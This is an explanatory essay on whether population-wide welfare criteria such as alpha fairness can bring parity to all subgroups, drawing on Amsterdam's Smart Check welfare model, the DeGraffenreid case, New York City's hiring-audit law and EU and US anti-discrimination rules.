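# Whether fairness across a whole population can bring parity to all subgroups without naming protected groups

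## The question and the terms it depends on

Group fairness requires an automated decision procedure to treat certain groups of people alike on average. Banks, employers and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a fraud check. An auditor of such a model usually starts with a list of protected groups, such as sexes, ethnic groups or age bands, that a law or a designer has named in advance for checking. The auditor compares some rate across the groups, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, and objects if the rates differ too much.

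Somebody has to draw up that list. The law names some groups, but Chen and Hooker (2021) point out in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* that there is no clear principle for choosing which others to add. When loans or places are scarce, a higher rate for one group usually means a lower rate for another, so somebody must also decide how to balance the groups' interests.

In 2024 Violet Chen, John Hooker and Derek Leben used welfare economics to judge the usual comparisons between groups. Hooker presented their paper at a conference in Uppsala that May, and it won the conference's best paper award, according to Davis in *Tepper School Study Offers a Better Way to Make AI Fairer*, an announcement from Carnegie Mellon University. Their model supports some kinds of parity under some conditions but often departs from parity. They left open whether a criterion of social welfare, applied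 to everyone at once, could bring reasonable parity to all groups, so that nobody would have to select the groups or balance their interests.

Two of them, Chen and Hooker, had earlier sounded surer, writing that "there is no need to decide which specific groups should be protected" because maximizing welfare tends to promote equity across all groups. The word "tends" is important. A population-wide criterion, meaning a fairness rule computed from the outcomes of all individuals without group labels, is easy to write but may not bring groups close to parity. Whether it does depends on what parity means.

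### Three parity measures, and why they conflict

Three measures recur in this literature. Demographic parity holds when each group has the same selection rate. Equalized odds, in the sense used here, holds when the qualified members of each group have the same selection rate. Predictive rate parity holds when qualified people make up the same share of those selected from each group.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives a mortgage example in which a bank has 8,000 applicants, 6,000 of them experienced workers and 2,000 of them young. An applicant is "qualified" if they would repay on time, as 2,000 of the experienced applicants and 200 of the young ones would. The base rate, or qualified share, is therefore one third for the experienced group and one tenth for the young group. The first pair of rows below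 uses the paper's counts, and the other two pairs apply different selections to the same applicants.

| Measure that fails | Group | Selected | Qualified among them | Selection rate | Selection rate among the qualified | Qualified share of the selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive rate parity | Experienced | 1,800 | 1,400 | 30% | 70% | 78% |
| | Young | 600 | 140 | 30% | 70% | 23% |
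| Equalized odds | Experienced | 1,800 | 600 | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| | Young | 600 | 200 | 30% | 100% | 33% |
| Demographic parity | Experienced | 2,000 | 1,400 | 33% | 70% | 70% |
| | Young | 200 | 140 | 10% | 70% | 70% |

Each selection satisfies two of the measures and fails the third, and no other selection would do better. If *s* is a group's selection rate, *v* is the qualified share of those selected and *b* is the base rate, then the selection rate among the group's qualified members is *sv/b*. Two groups with the same *s* and *v* can have the same *sv/b* only if their base rates are equal or the bank selects nobody who is qualified (*v* = 0).

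Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *Maximal Fairness*, reached the same result in a wider search. They worked out which of seven common fairness measures can hold at the same time when base rates differ. Every pair can, but only five of the 35 possible triples can, and the three measures in the table are not one of those triples.

Many writers define equalized odds more strictly, adding that the selection rate must also be the same among the *unqualified* members of each group. The first selection in the table fails that test because the bank picks 10% of the experienced applicants who would default and 26% of the young ones. The last selection also fails, with rates of 15% and 3%, and illustrates a drawback that Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, attribute to combining equal treatment of the qualified with predictive parity. The strict version conflicts especially strongly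 with demographic parity. A group's overall selection rate is an average of its rates among the qualified and the unqualified, weighted by the base rate. If those two rates are the same across groups but the base rates differ, the overall rates can match only when qualified and unqualified applicants are equally likely to be selected. Bargh and colleagues conclude that the bank is then left with random selection.

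This conflict became public through COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. As Defrance and De Bie recount, critics objected that its error rates differed between Black and white defendants, while its makers replied that its risk scores were equally accurate for both groups. So a population-wide criterion cannot bring all three kinds of parity to all groups at once unless their base rates match.

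### Utility and social welfare

All three measures count decisions without accounting for how much each one matters to the person affected. Davis gives the example of a refused mortgage, which may do far more harm to someone from a disadvantaged group than to someone who is better off. Groups refused at equal rates would then suffer quite unequal harm.

Welfare economists start from how a decision harms or benefits people. A person's utility is a number that measures how well off a decision leaves them, and a social welfare function combines everyone's utilities into one number, so a planner can rank the possible outcomes. Chen and Hooker frame this as an optimization problem in which the planner picks the decision with the highest social welfare from those that the budget and other constraints allow.

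The function at issue in most of what follows is alpha fairness. For utilities $u_1,\dots,u_n$ it is

$$W_\alpha(u)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{1-\alpha}\displaystyle\sum_i u_i^{\,1-\alpha} & \text{for } \alpha\ge 0,\ \alpha\neq 1,\\[2ex] \displaystyle\sum_i \log u_i & \text{for } \alpha=1.\end{cases}$$

At α = 0, this is the sum of utilities, the utilitarian criterion. At α = 1, it is proportional fairness, also called Nash welfare. As α goes to infinity, only the worst-off person's utility matters, which is the maximin criterion. The survey *Operational Research* (2023) traces this criterion to the philosopher John Rawls.

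A small example shows what the parameter does. Suppose a planner can give two people utilities of 1 and 16, or 4 and 9, or 5 and 5. The sums are 17, 13 and 10, so at α = 0 the lopsided option wins. Maximizing the sum of logarithms amounts to maximizing the product, and the products are 16, 36 and 25, so at α = 1 the planner picks 4 and 9. The equal split wins only once α is large, somewhere between 3 and 4. The reason is that a small gain to a person with utility *u* counts in proportion to $u^{-\alpha}$. At α = 1 a gain to someone with half as much utility counts double, and at α = 2 it counts four times as much. (For α of 1 or more, everyone's utility has to be above zero, so even a rejected applicant must count as having something.)

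Computing $W_\alpha$ requires only people's utilities, not their group membership. Its value stays the same if two people swap utilities, a property called anonymity. Chen and Hooker show that demographic parity can also be written as a welfare function: 1 minus the absolute difference between the selection rates of a protected group and of everyone else. But computing that function requires knowing who belongs to the protected group.

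The formula uses no group labels, but somebody still has to set α. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, stress that even the unweighted sum, which may look neutral, reflects a judgement about how benefits should be distributed. They also list the standing objections to welfare economics, including that it requires someone to measure utility and compare it between people. In the mortgage case, somebody must put a figure on how much worse a refusal is for a poor applicant than for a rich one, and that figure may partly determine whose interests get extra weight, as the list of protected groups did before.

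### Exact parity, a bounded gap or a guaranteed minimum

"Reasonable parity" could mean at least three things, and a criterion may achieve one of them without the others.

Exact parity means that the groups compared have the same average outcome. It is the easiest form of parity to define, but people rarely check for it in practice because two real groups almost never have identical averages.

A bounded gap is looser than strict equality. It requires only that the difference or the ratio between group averages stay within a stated limit. *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025) restates demographic parity and equalized odds this way, replacing equality in the original definitions with a tolerance ε. The choice between difference and ratio matters because a small difference can be a large ratio. Selection rates of 3% and 1% differ by only two percentage points, but one group is selected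 at three times the rate of the other.

A guaranteed minimum assures each group a stated level of outcome, whatever other groups get. The case for it is that exact parity and a bounded gap can both be met by making the better-off group worse off, without helping anyone. In the last selection in the table, the bank selects 33% of experienced applicants and 10% of young ones. It could reach exact demographic parity by cutting the experienced group from 2,000 places to 600, which would lower that group's rate to 10% and leave young applicants no better off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down and instead proposes "minimum rate constraints", which require every group to reach a set level, so making one group worse off doesn't help meet them. However, a guaranteed minimum doesn't limit inequality, so with a floor of 10%, another group could still have a rate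 of 90%.

### Why "all groups" cannot mean every subgroup

So far the groups have been two age bands, but the open question was about *all* groups. If that means every subset of the population, exact parity of outcomes is impossible whenever the bank selects some people and rejects others.

The people the bank selects are a subgroup of the applicants, and so are the people it rejects. The selection rate is 100% in the first subgroup and 0% in the second, however fair the selection method, so parity across all subgroups is impossible. Allowing a limited gap between subgroups doesn't help, because this gap is already as large as possible. The bank can still guarantee every subgroup a minimum, but the guarantee means little because the minimum can be no higher than what a rejected applicant has.

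Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) argue in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that critics could call any imperfect model unfair to the people it misclassified, if they could define that group after seeing the results. They regard this as overfitting a fairness rule, and they ask for parity only across large subgroups that can be described by protected attributes, such as combinations of race and sex.

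It seems right that nobody cares about a "group" made up of rejected applicants, but excluding such groups requires deciding which subsets matter, which is a version of the task that the population-wide criterion was supposed to remove. The problem also extends beyond yes-or-no decisions. A single person is a subgroup, so exact parity for every subgroup requires the same outcome for every individual. A planner can sometimes arrange that with money or another divisible good, but a bank with 2,400 mortgages for 8,000 applicants cannot.

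A lottery can equalize chances instead of outcomes. Suppose the bank draws 2,400 of the 8,000 names at random. Before the draw, every applicant has a 30% chance, so every subgroup has an expected selection rate of 30%, including subgroups that nobody has thought of. The counterexample doesn't apply yet, because nobody knows who will be selected. It applies once the draw is over, and small subgroups may do badly by luck. A given set of ten applicants has roughly a 3% chance of having no one selected.

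In expectation, the lottery satisfies both demographic parity and the strict version of equalized odds. In the example from Bargh and colleagues, the only selection that meets both has exactly the counts expected from the lottery. The lottery does not satisfy predictive rate parity, because a third of the experienced applicants drawn would repay but only a tenth of the young ones would.

The equal lottery works for every subgroup because nothing in it depends on who would benefit. But on average only 660 of the 2,400 people drawn would repay, against 1,540 in the first selection in the table. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) provides a comparison from real records, using Swiss data from 2003 to study who should get help with finding work. The aim was to reach people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least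 a year. Among those who had received no help, 44% stayed unemployed that long. Among the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, the figure was 63.3%, averaged over three types of model. An equal lottery would bring it back down to about 44%.

Jain and colleagues favour lotteries, but not one that gives everyone an equal chance. They follow the philosopher John Broome, who held that people with stronger claims to a scarce good should have a better chance of getting it, and that people with weaker claims should still have some chance. An equal lottery doesn't meet the first condition. They tested a compromise that gives half the places to the people with the highest predictions and fills the other half by lottery from those near the cut-off. This lowered the measure above by only 0.8%. But when chances depend on claims, a subgroup whose members have weaker claims on average will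 generally have a lower average chance, so the chance is no longer a uniform 30% across subgroups.

"Reasonable parity for all groups" therefore has to be weaker than equality for every subset, and a criterion that offers it should lose less than a random draw does. A useful answer will include which subgroups a given criterion covers, how close they come to parity, and a figure for what the rest of the population gives up. It will also have to include the choices that remain, since a designer who no longer picks groups may still pick a value of α, a scale of utility or a limit on the gap.

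## Amsterdam's Smart Check: removing bias for the groups a city chose

The usual alternative to a population-wide criterion is to name the groups and correct the model for them, and the city of Amsterdam tried this with unusual care. Between 2019 and 2023 it developed Smart Check, a statistical model for deciding which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The city picked a measure of fairness, found a gap between groups and corrected it. It released its code and documents when journalists asked. Most of the published figures come from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, in which the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports describes tests that it designed and the city ran.

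### The model and its first results

Normally a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to the investigations department. The city wanted Smart Check to do this first screening instead, so that fewer people would be investigated and a larger share of investigations would find an error. The city's data scientists trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

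The model used 15 features, among them an applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier benefits. None was a protected attribute. According to the City of Amsterdam, the developers considered using age but removed it and other variables after an advisory council of residents and interest groups objected. *Hoe 'algoprudentie' kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* (Meuwese, Parie and Voogt, 2024) explains that a model of this type scores each feature separately and adds the scores. The model flagged an application if the resulting risk score was above 0.56.

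A flag sent an application to human review but did not reject it. According to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether the application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit.

Leaving out nationality did not make the model neutral between nationalities, because other features can correlate with it. Lighthouse Reports used four measures to compare the original model's flags for applicants with and without Dutch citizenship. A flag is "wrong" here if the application did not warrant investigation.

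| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Share of the group's flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not warrant investigation (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |

The first row compares the groups on demographic parity, except that here selection is a burden instead of a benefit. The second row corresponds to predictive rate parity, and by this measure Dutch applicants were the disadvantaged group instead, because a flag on one of them was more likely to be a mistake.

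The city chose the measure in the third row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It argued that the measure in the second row was more about the model's efficiency than about harm to vulnerable groups. The rate for non-Dutch people was about 30% higher than for Dutch people on the city's measure, and 70% higher on the false positive rate.

The two measures differ because the city divided the number of wrongful flags by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did warrant investigation. If *b* is the share of a group whose applications warranted it, the city's measure equals the false positive rate multiplied by 1 − *b*. The figures in the table imply that *b* was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. If the city had achieved exact parity on its own measure, with 15% of each group wrongly flagged, the false positive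 rates would still have been about 37% and 28%. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch people would have been almost a third more likely to be flagged than Dutch people, despite there being no bias by the city's measure.

The city also ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Human experts reviewed the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The Pulitzer Center reports that the model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

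### Reweighting by nationality

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula for this technique. Each case gets the weight

$$w=\frac{P(\text{group})\times P(\text{outcome})}{P(\text{group and outcome})},$$

which is the share of such cases one would expect if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual share.

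In an invented example of 1,000 past cases, half are Western and half non-Western. Investigators found a problem in 200 of the Western cases and 300 of the non-Western ones. If nationality and outcome were unrelated, each group would have 250 cases with a problem and 250 without. A Western case with a problem therefore gets a weight of 250/200, or 1.25, and a non-Western case with a problem gets 250/300, or about 0.83. For cases without a problem, the weights are reversed, with about 0.83 for Western and 1.25 for non-Western. After weighting, problem cases make up half of each group, and the developers retrain the model on the weighted data. Lighthouse Reports describes weights that moved in the same directions in Amsterdam.

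So the method needs group labels during training, but the finished model still does not use nationality to score a new applicant. The weights can work only indirectly, by changing how the model scores features that are more common in one group than the other. Those changes apply to everyone with those features, whatever their nationality.

In testing, the correction did what the city wanted and gave two named groups, Western and non-Western applicants, almost the same share of wrongful flags. On another measure, the share of flags that were wrong, the gap between the groups grew substantially, as one would expect when base rates differ.

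The city did not try to correct for anything besides nationality. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than people without children, and the difference grew after the reweighting. Lighthouse Reports infers that making the model fairer by nationality made it less fair to parents. One plausible explanation is that the reweighting changed how the model scored shared features such as housing or past benefits, which would affect parents too, but the cause is not identified in the published analysis. A spokesperson later told the journalists that the city's bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children.

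Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality might still leave women with a migration background worse off, or just those in certain postcodes. The list of such combinations soon becomes very long.

A smaller gap is also not necessarily an improvement, because it can come from treating one group worse. Ionescu and colleagues tested reweighting on simulated medical data, where the harm is missing someone who is ill. When a minority group had the higher rate of illness, reweighting raised that group's share of missed cases by 6 percentage points. About three quarters of the improvement in parity came from this increase rather than from gains for the other group. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. In a welfare check, the harm is being wrongly flagged, so the same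 shift would favour the group with more recorded problems and put extra flags on the other. Amsterdam's parity may have come partly from wrongly flagging more Western applicants, which would be levelling down.

### The pilot

The city then used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications in the summer of 2023, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, but it began in April according to the city's own accounts.)

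The biases returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations rose, and they were barely more likely than before to find an application that warranted investigation.

The City of Amsterdam gives a more favorable account of the same pilot, in which the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives. The two accounts seem incompatible unless they count false positives differently. The city said its analysis was inconclusive on whether the model discriminated. For that reason, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and the council agreed the following April.

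### What the choice of groups explains

The worse result for parents appeared in testing, before the pilot, and the reweighting was the change the city had made to the model. The choice of groups explains this reasonably well, because the city corrected for nationality but did not measure parenthood, and so did not notice the worse result for parents. It also explains why the correction did not address the original gap between men and women.

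It does not explain why the nationality bias reversed, because nationality was the one attribute the city corrected for. At least four other things could have contributed.

One possible explanation is the threshold for flagging an applicant. Investigators had found a problem in more than half of the training cases, while caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. A model trained on such data will tend to give ordinary applicants scores that are too high. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was probably too low and that raising it could easily have reduced the number of flags. But it finds the reversal in bias harder to explain, since a threshold that is too low for everyone need not hurt one nationality more than another.

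The applicants may also have changed. The weights depend on how strongly nationality and recorded problems were correlated in past cases. If that correlation was weaker among 2023 applicants, the same weights would have overcorrected, to the disadvantage of Dutch applicants. This would fit the direction of the reversal, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

Whether a flag was "wrong" also depended on the judgement of the city's staff, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. The pilot produced more wrongful flags for women and Dutch nationals, the same pattern the city had already found in its caseworkers' decisions. This may be a coincidence, or it may reflect how staff judged the cases, in which case not all of the measured bias came from the model.

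1,600 applications is not many once an analyst divides them into groups and counts only the wrongful flags. Suppose half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. If its rate for women were 22% higher, it would have wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the figure would be closer to one in thirty. So the city's word "inconclusive" may be fair for the gap between the sexes, depending on how many women and men the model wrongly flagged.

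Lighthouse Reports acknowledges several limitations in its analysis. Privacy law kept it from seeing individual records, so the city ran the tests and returned totals, which the journalists had to trust. They saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, and were more concerned that the city could not fully reproduce its own results. The city could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain, although they pointed in the same direction. The totals also covered only one attribute at a time, such as sex, citizenship or parenthood, so they cannot show whether de Zwart was right about migrant women.

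The city has not tried again. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser there, told the journalists in March 2025 that it would no longer use AI to evaluate welfare applicants. The city went back to caseworkers and has several times postponed a promised report on human bias in the process. Its Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

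### What a population-wide criterion would have needed

The city counted wrongful flags, but a welfare function would need a figure for how much a wrongful investigation harms each applicant. Investigators in Amsterdam can request bank records, summon people to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and payments may be late during an investigation. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), a review of risk profiling by governments, lists severe distress, stigma and problem debts among the results.

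Suppose two applicants have utilities of 10 and 4, and a wrongful investigation would lower either one's utility by 2. At α = 0, the two investigations count equally. At α = 1, the loss is log(10/8), or about 0.22, for the first applicant and log(4/2), or about 0.69, for the second, so the second investigation counts about three times as much. A planner using this criterion would need stronger evidence before investigating the worse-off applicant. The planner would also have to put the gains from justified investigations on the same scale. The city had projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

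This would not guarantee equal rates of wrongful flags between men and women or between nationalities. It could have protected parents without anyone listing them as a group, but only if the estimate of harm accounted for the children in a household. If the same standard figure for harm were used for every applicant, a late payment to a single parent of three would count the same as one to a person living alone on the same income.

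## Laws that name the groups: from DeGraffenreid to hiring audits

Amsterdam decided for itself which groups to check. An employer usually has less freedom, because anti-discrimination law lists the protected characteristics. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment, and its list includes race and sex. A short list is easy to apply, but it can miss people whose disadvantage appears only when two characteristics combine. An American court heard such a case in 1976.

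### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

In January 1974, General Motors (GM) cut its St. Louis assembly plant from 8,561 workers to 6,378. Its union contract required it to lay off the most recently hired workers first. The contract rule didn't mention race or sex, but the cuts reached everyone hired after May 1968, and GM had hired nearly all of the plant's Black women since then. About a quarter of the workforce lost their jobs, including every Black woman except one janitor.

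The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit described GM's hiring history in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970, GM employed only one Black woman at the plant, as a janitor. Until May 1970, the company kept women off most of the assembly line, citing Missouri laws that limited women's hours and barred them from working near moving machinery. It employed some women to make seats and upholstery, but none were Black. GM then hired 6 Black women for production jobs in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973, so most had worked there for about a year or less when the layoffs came.

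Five of these women sued. They argued that the seniority rule carried GM's past discrimination forward, and they wanted to sue on behalf of Black women specifically. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri refused to allow this. Judge Wangelin held that they could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". He thought combining the two would create a "super-remedy" that Congress had not intended. He also feared that if Black women counted as a protected group, courts would have to recognize every other combination.

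The judge then considered the sex and race claims separately. The sex claim failed partly because GM had employed women before Title VII took effect, although those women were white. He accepted that the race claim was viable but wanted to merge it with another race suit against GM. The judge in that suit refused, so the DeGraffenreid judge dismissed the race claim, leaving the women free to bring it again.

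The appeal court did not fully accept this reasoning. It upheld part of the result on other grounds, because two new Supreme Court rulings had given seniority systems more protection. Other courts later disagreed with Wangelin more openly, including a federal appeal court, which held in 1980 that Title VII protects Black women as such.

In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) used *DeGraffenreid* and two other cases to introduce the idea of intersectionality. In one of the others, a Black woman claimed that a helicopter maker had passed her over for promotion. The court would not let her represent all women because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. She could then use only statistics on qualified Black women, and there were too few of them to prove anything. In the other case, a court refused to let Black women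 represent Black men. The *DeGraffenreid* court had thus treated Black women as having no separate claim, while the other two courts treated them as too different from other women or Black men to represent them.

Crenshaw compared discrimination to traffic at an intersection, where cars may hit a person from one direction or from several at once. A Black woman may suffer discrimination for her race, for her sex or for both, or in a way that affects neither white women nor Black men. Crenshaw also pointed out that white men who sue for "reverse discrimination" combine race and sex too, and she had found no court that rejected their claims for that reason. If she was right, courts were already accepting some claims that combined race and sex without recognizing that they did so.

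### New York City's impact ratios

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires the kind of comparison that Wangelin ruled out. It covers software that screens people for jobs or promotions in the city. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

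The auditor works out an impact ratio for each category of people:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of the category}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected category}}$$

When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median for all applicants.

The auditor makes the calculation separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The city took its categories from a form that employers use to report the makeup of their workforce to the federal government. Two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories make 14 combinations.

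An invented example with 1,000 applicants and only two racial categories shows why the combinations matter.

| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 550 | 275 | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 450 | 215 | 47.8% | 0.96 |
| White | 800 | 400 | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| Black | 200 | 90 | 45.0% | 0.90 |
| White men | 400 | 200 | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| White women | 400 | 200 | 50.0% | 1.00 |
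| Black men | 150 | 75 | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 50 | 15 | 30.0% | 0.60 |

Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) stress in *Auditing the Audits* that this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test. It amounts to demographic parity with a bounded gap. The tool in the example passes easily on sex and on race, but Black women have a ratio of only 0.60. They make up a ninth of the women and a quarter of the Black applicants, so the results for other women and for Black men hide theirs.

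The employer could raise that ratio to 0.80 by selecting fewer people from the group with the highest selection rate, without selecting any more Black women. Like demographic parity, the ratio also doesn't account for qualifications.

An auditor may leave a category out of the calculation if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the number of applicants in that category, their selection rate and the auditor's reason for omitting it. New York City's rule includes a worked example with 2,571 applicants, in which women have a ratio of 0.979 and no racial category falls below 0.84. When sex and race are combined, Native American or Alaska Native women have a ratio of 0.789, because the tool selected 7 of 17. These women are under 1% of the applicants, so the auditor could omit their category, the only one below 0.8.

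The exemption is defensible, since one more selection would have raised that ratio to 0.90, and figures this unstable are hard to interpret. But it burdens some groups more than others. In the example, three of the 14 combinations are small enough to omit: Native American men, Native American women, and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women.

The law also doesn't set a ratio that employers must meet. An employer who publishes a ratio of 0.60 complies as long as the audit and notices are in order. By itself, Local Law 144 doesn't secure exact parity, a bounded gap or a guaranteed minimum for anyone. It requires employers to publish figures about certain groups and leaves others to act on them. It doesn't cover age, disability or pregnancy, and an earlier study cited by Gerchick and colleagues linked this omission to industry lobbying.

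### How well the audits work

Gerchick and colleagues searched for the published audits for more than a year and found 116, dated from July 2023 to early November 2024. These covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. The companies without published audits did not necessarily break the law, because much of this software may fall outside it. The city's rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their tool qualifies, so outsiders cannot tell an exempt company from one that is ignoring the law. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

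Wright and colleagues found 13 audit reports containing 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. These ratios may not be representative, because employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them. Candidates can still sue for discrimination under Local Law 144, and a low ratio could help their case. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so the total could become large if the city enforced the law consistently.

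The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called that enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The criticisms included poor handling of complaints and inaccurate checks on whether companies had complied.

Even a published audit can mislead, because many applicants don't state their race or sex. Auditors count these people but leave them out of the ratios. The city's worked example has 250 of them. If just 22 were Black applicants the tool had rejected, the ratio for Black applicants would drop from 0.84 to slightly below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide violations of the four-fifths rule in the real audits too.

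They also object that some of the required measures don't reflect how employers use the tools. The median is probably the clearest case. Suppose half of the men and half of the women score above it, but the employer interviews only the top 5%, who are all men. The audit would report a ratio of 1.00 for both sexes.

### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

An auditor in Europe may not be allowed to hold the group labels. The EU's data protection law generally prohibits organizations from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex, age or nationality. The AI Act of 2024 made an exception that let companies developing "high-risk" AI systems use such data to find and correct bias. High-risk systems include many tools for hiring, credit and public benefits.

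The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added Article 4a, which extended the exception to organizations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

An organization may use the data only if strictly necessary, and six conditions apply. The first is that no other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would work. The organization must also limit reuse of the sensitive data and protect it with measures such as pseudonyms, restrict who has access, and keep it from other parties. It must delete the data when it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and it must record why nothing else would have worked.

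The new permission doesn't require the added organizations to look for bias. Article 10 of the AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for it, but the regulation that granted the permission also postponed the high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. In late 2026, many European companies are therefore allowed to hold these labels for bias testing but don't yet have a duty under the Act to test.

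If a population-wide criterion let a company find and correct the bias without labels, using labels would no longer be strictly necessary, so the first condition would not be met and the exception would not apply. This seems unlikely to happen often, because the bias the company must look for includes discrimination prohibited by EU law, which the law defines by characteristics such as ethnic origin. A measure that ignores ethnic origin can't show whether people of one origin fared worse than others.

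EU law has a similar case to *DeGraffenreid*. In *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016), a retired lecturer challenged a pension scheme that paid a surviving partner only if the couple had married or entered a civil partnership before the member turned 60. Ireland did not recognize civil partnerships until after he had turned 60. The EU's Court of Justice found no unlawful discrimination by age or by sexual orientation, and held that combining the two grounds could not create a new kind of discrimination if there was none on either ground alone.

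### Disparate impact in the United States

Under disparate impact law, an American worker can challenge a hiring practice that is neutral on its face but puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Crenshaw writes that in the courts of her time, the worker presented statistics showing the disadvantage, the employer could answer that the business needed the practice, and the worker could then reply that a less discriminatory alternative existed. The Supreme Court accepted this type of claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991.

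The federal government largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law in 2025. In April, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give this enforcement low priority. In September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workplace discrimination complaints, moved to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal money.

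An executive order can't repeal a statute, however, so at the end of 2025 Title VII still allowed workers to bring disparate-impact claims in court themselves, though suing without the commission's help is slower and more expensive. Only Congress or the Supreme Court could end their right to bring these claims.

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a good overall result for Black candidates did not excuse the harm to those whom a test had excluded. Black candidates for promotion in a state agency had passed a written test at 68% of the white rate. The state then promoted enough of those who passed that 22.9% of Black candidates were promoted, against 13.5% of white candidates. A good overall result for the entire population would presumably be an even weaker defence.

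### Whether a population-wide criterion would be enough

In New York City, an employer that selects applicants by maximizing a social welfare function could not comply by showing regulators only the resulting level of welfare. The published summary must contain the impact ratios, which cannot be calculated from a welfare total.

The table above shows why. If each selected applicant has a utility of 2 and each rejected applicant a utility of 1, social welfare at α = 1 is the sum of the logarithms, 490 × log 2, or about 340. It would be the same if the employer had rejected all 50 Black women and given their 15 places to white men. A more realistic measure of utility might distinguish these cases, for example if Black women had lower incomes and gained more from a job, but it would not reveal the selection rates either.

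In a disparate-impact suit, the employer could cite the welfare criterion to explain its selections. The worker would still present statistics comparing groups, and the court would still ask whether the business needed the practice. A public agency in the EU has no impact ratios to publish, but a discrimination claim against it will also rest on a comparison between groups that the law names.

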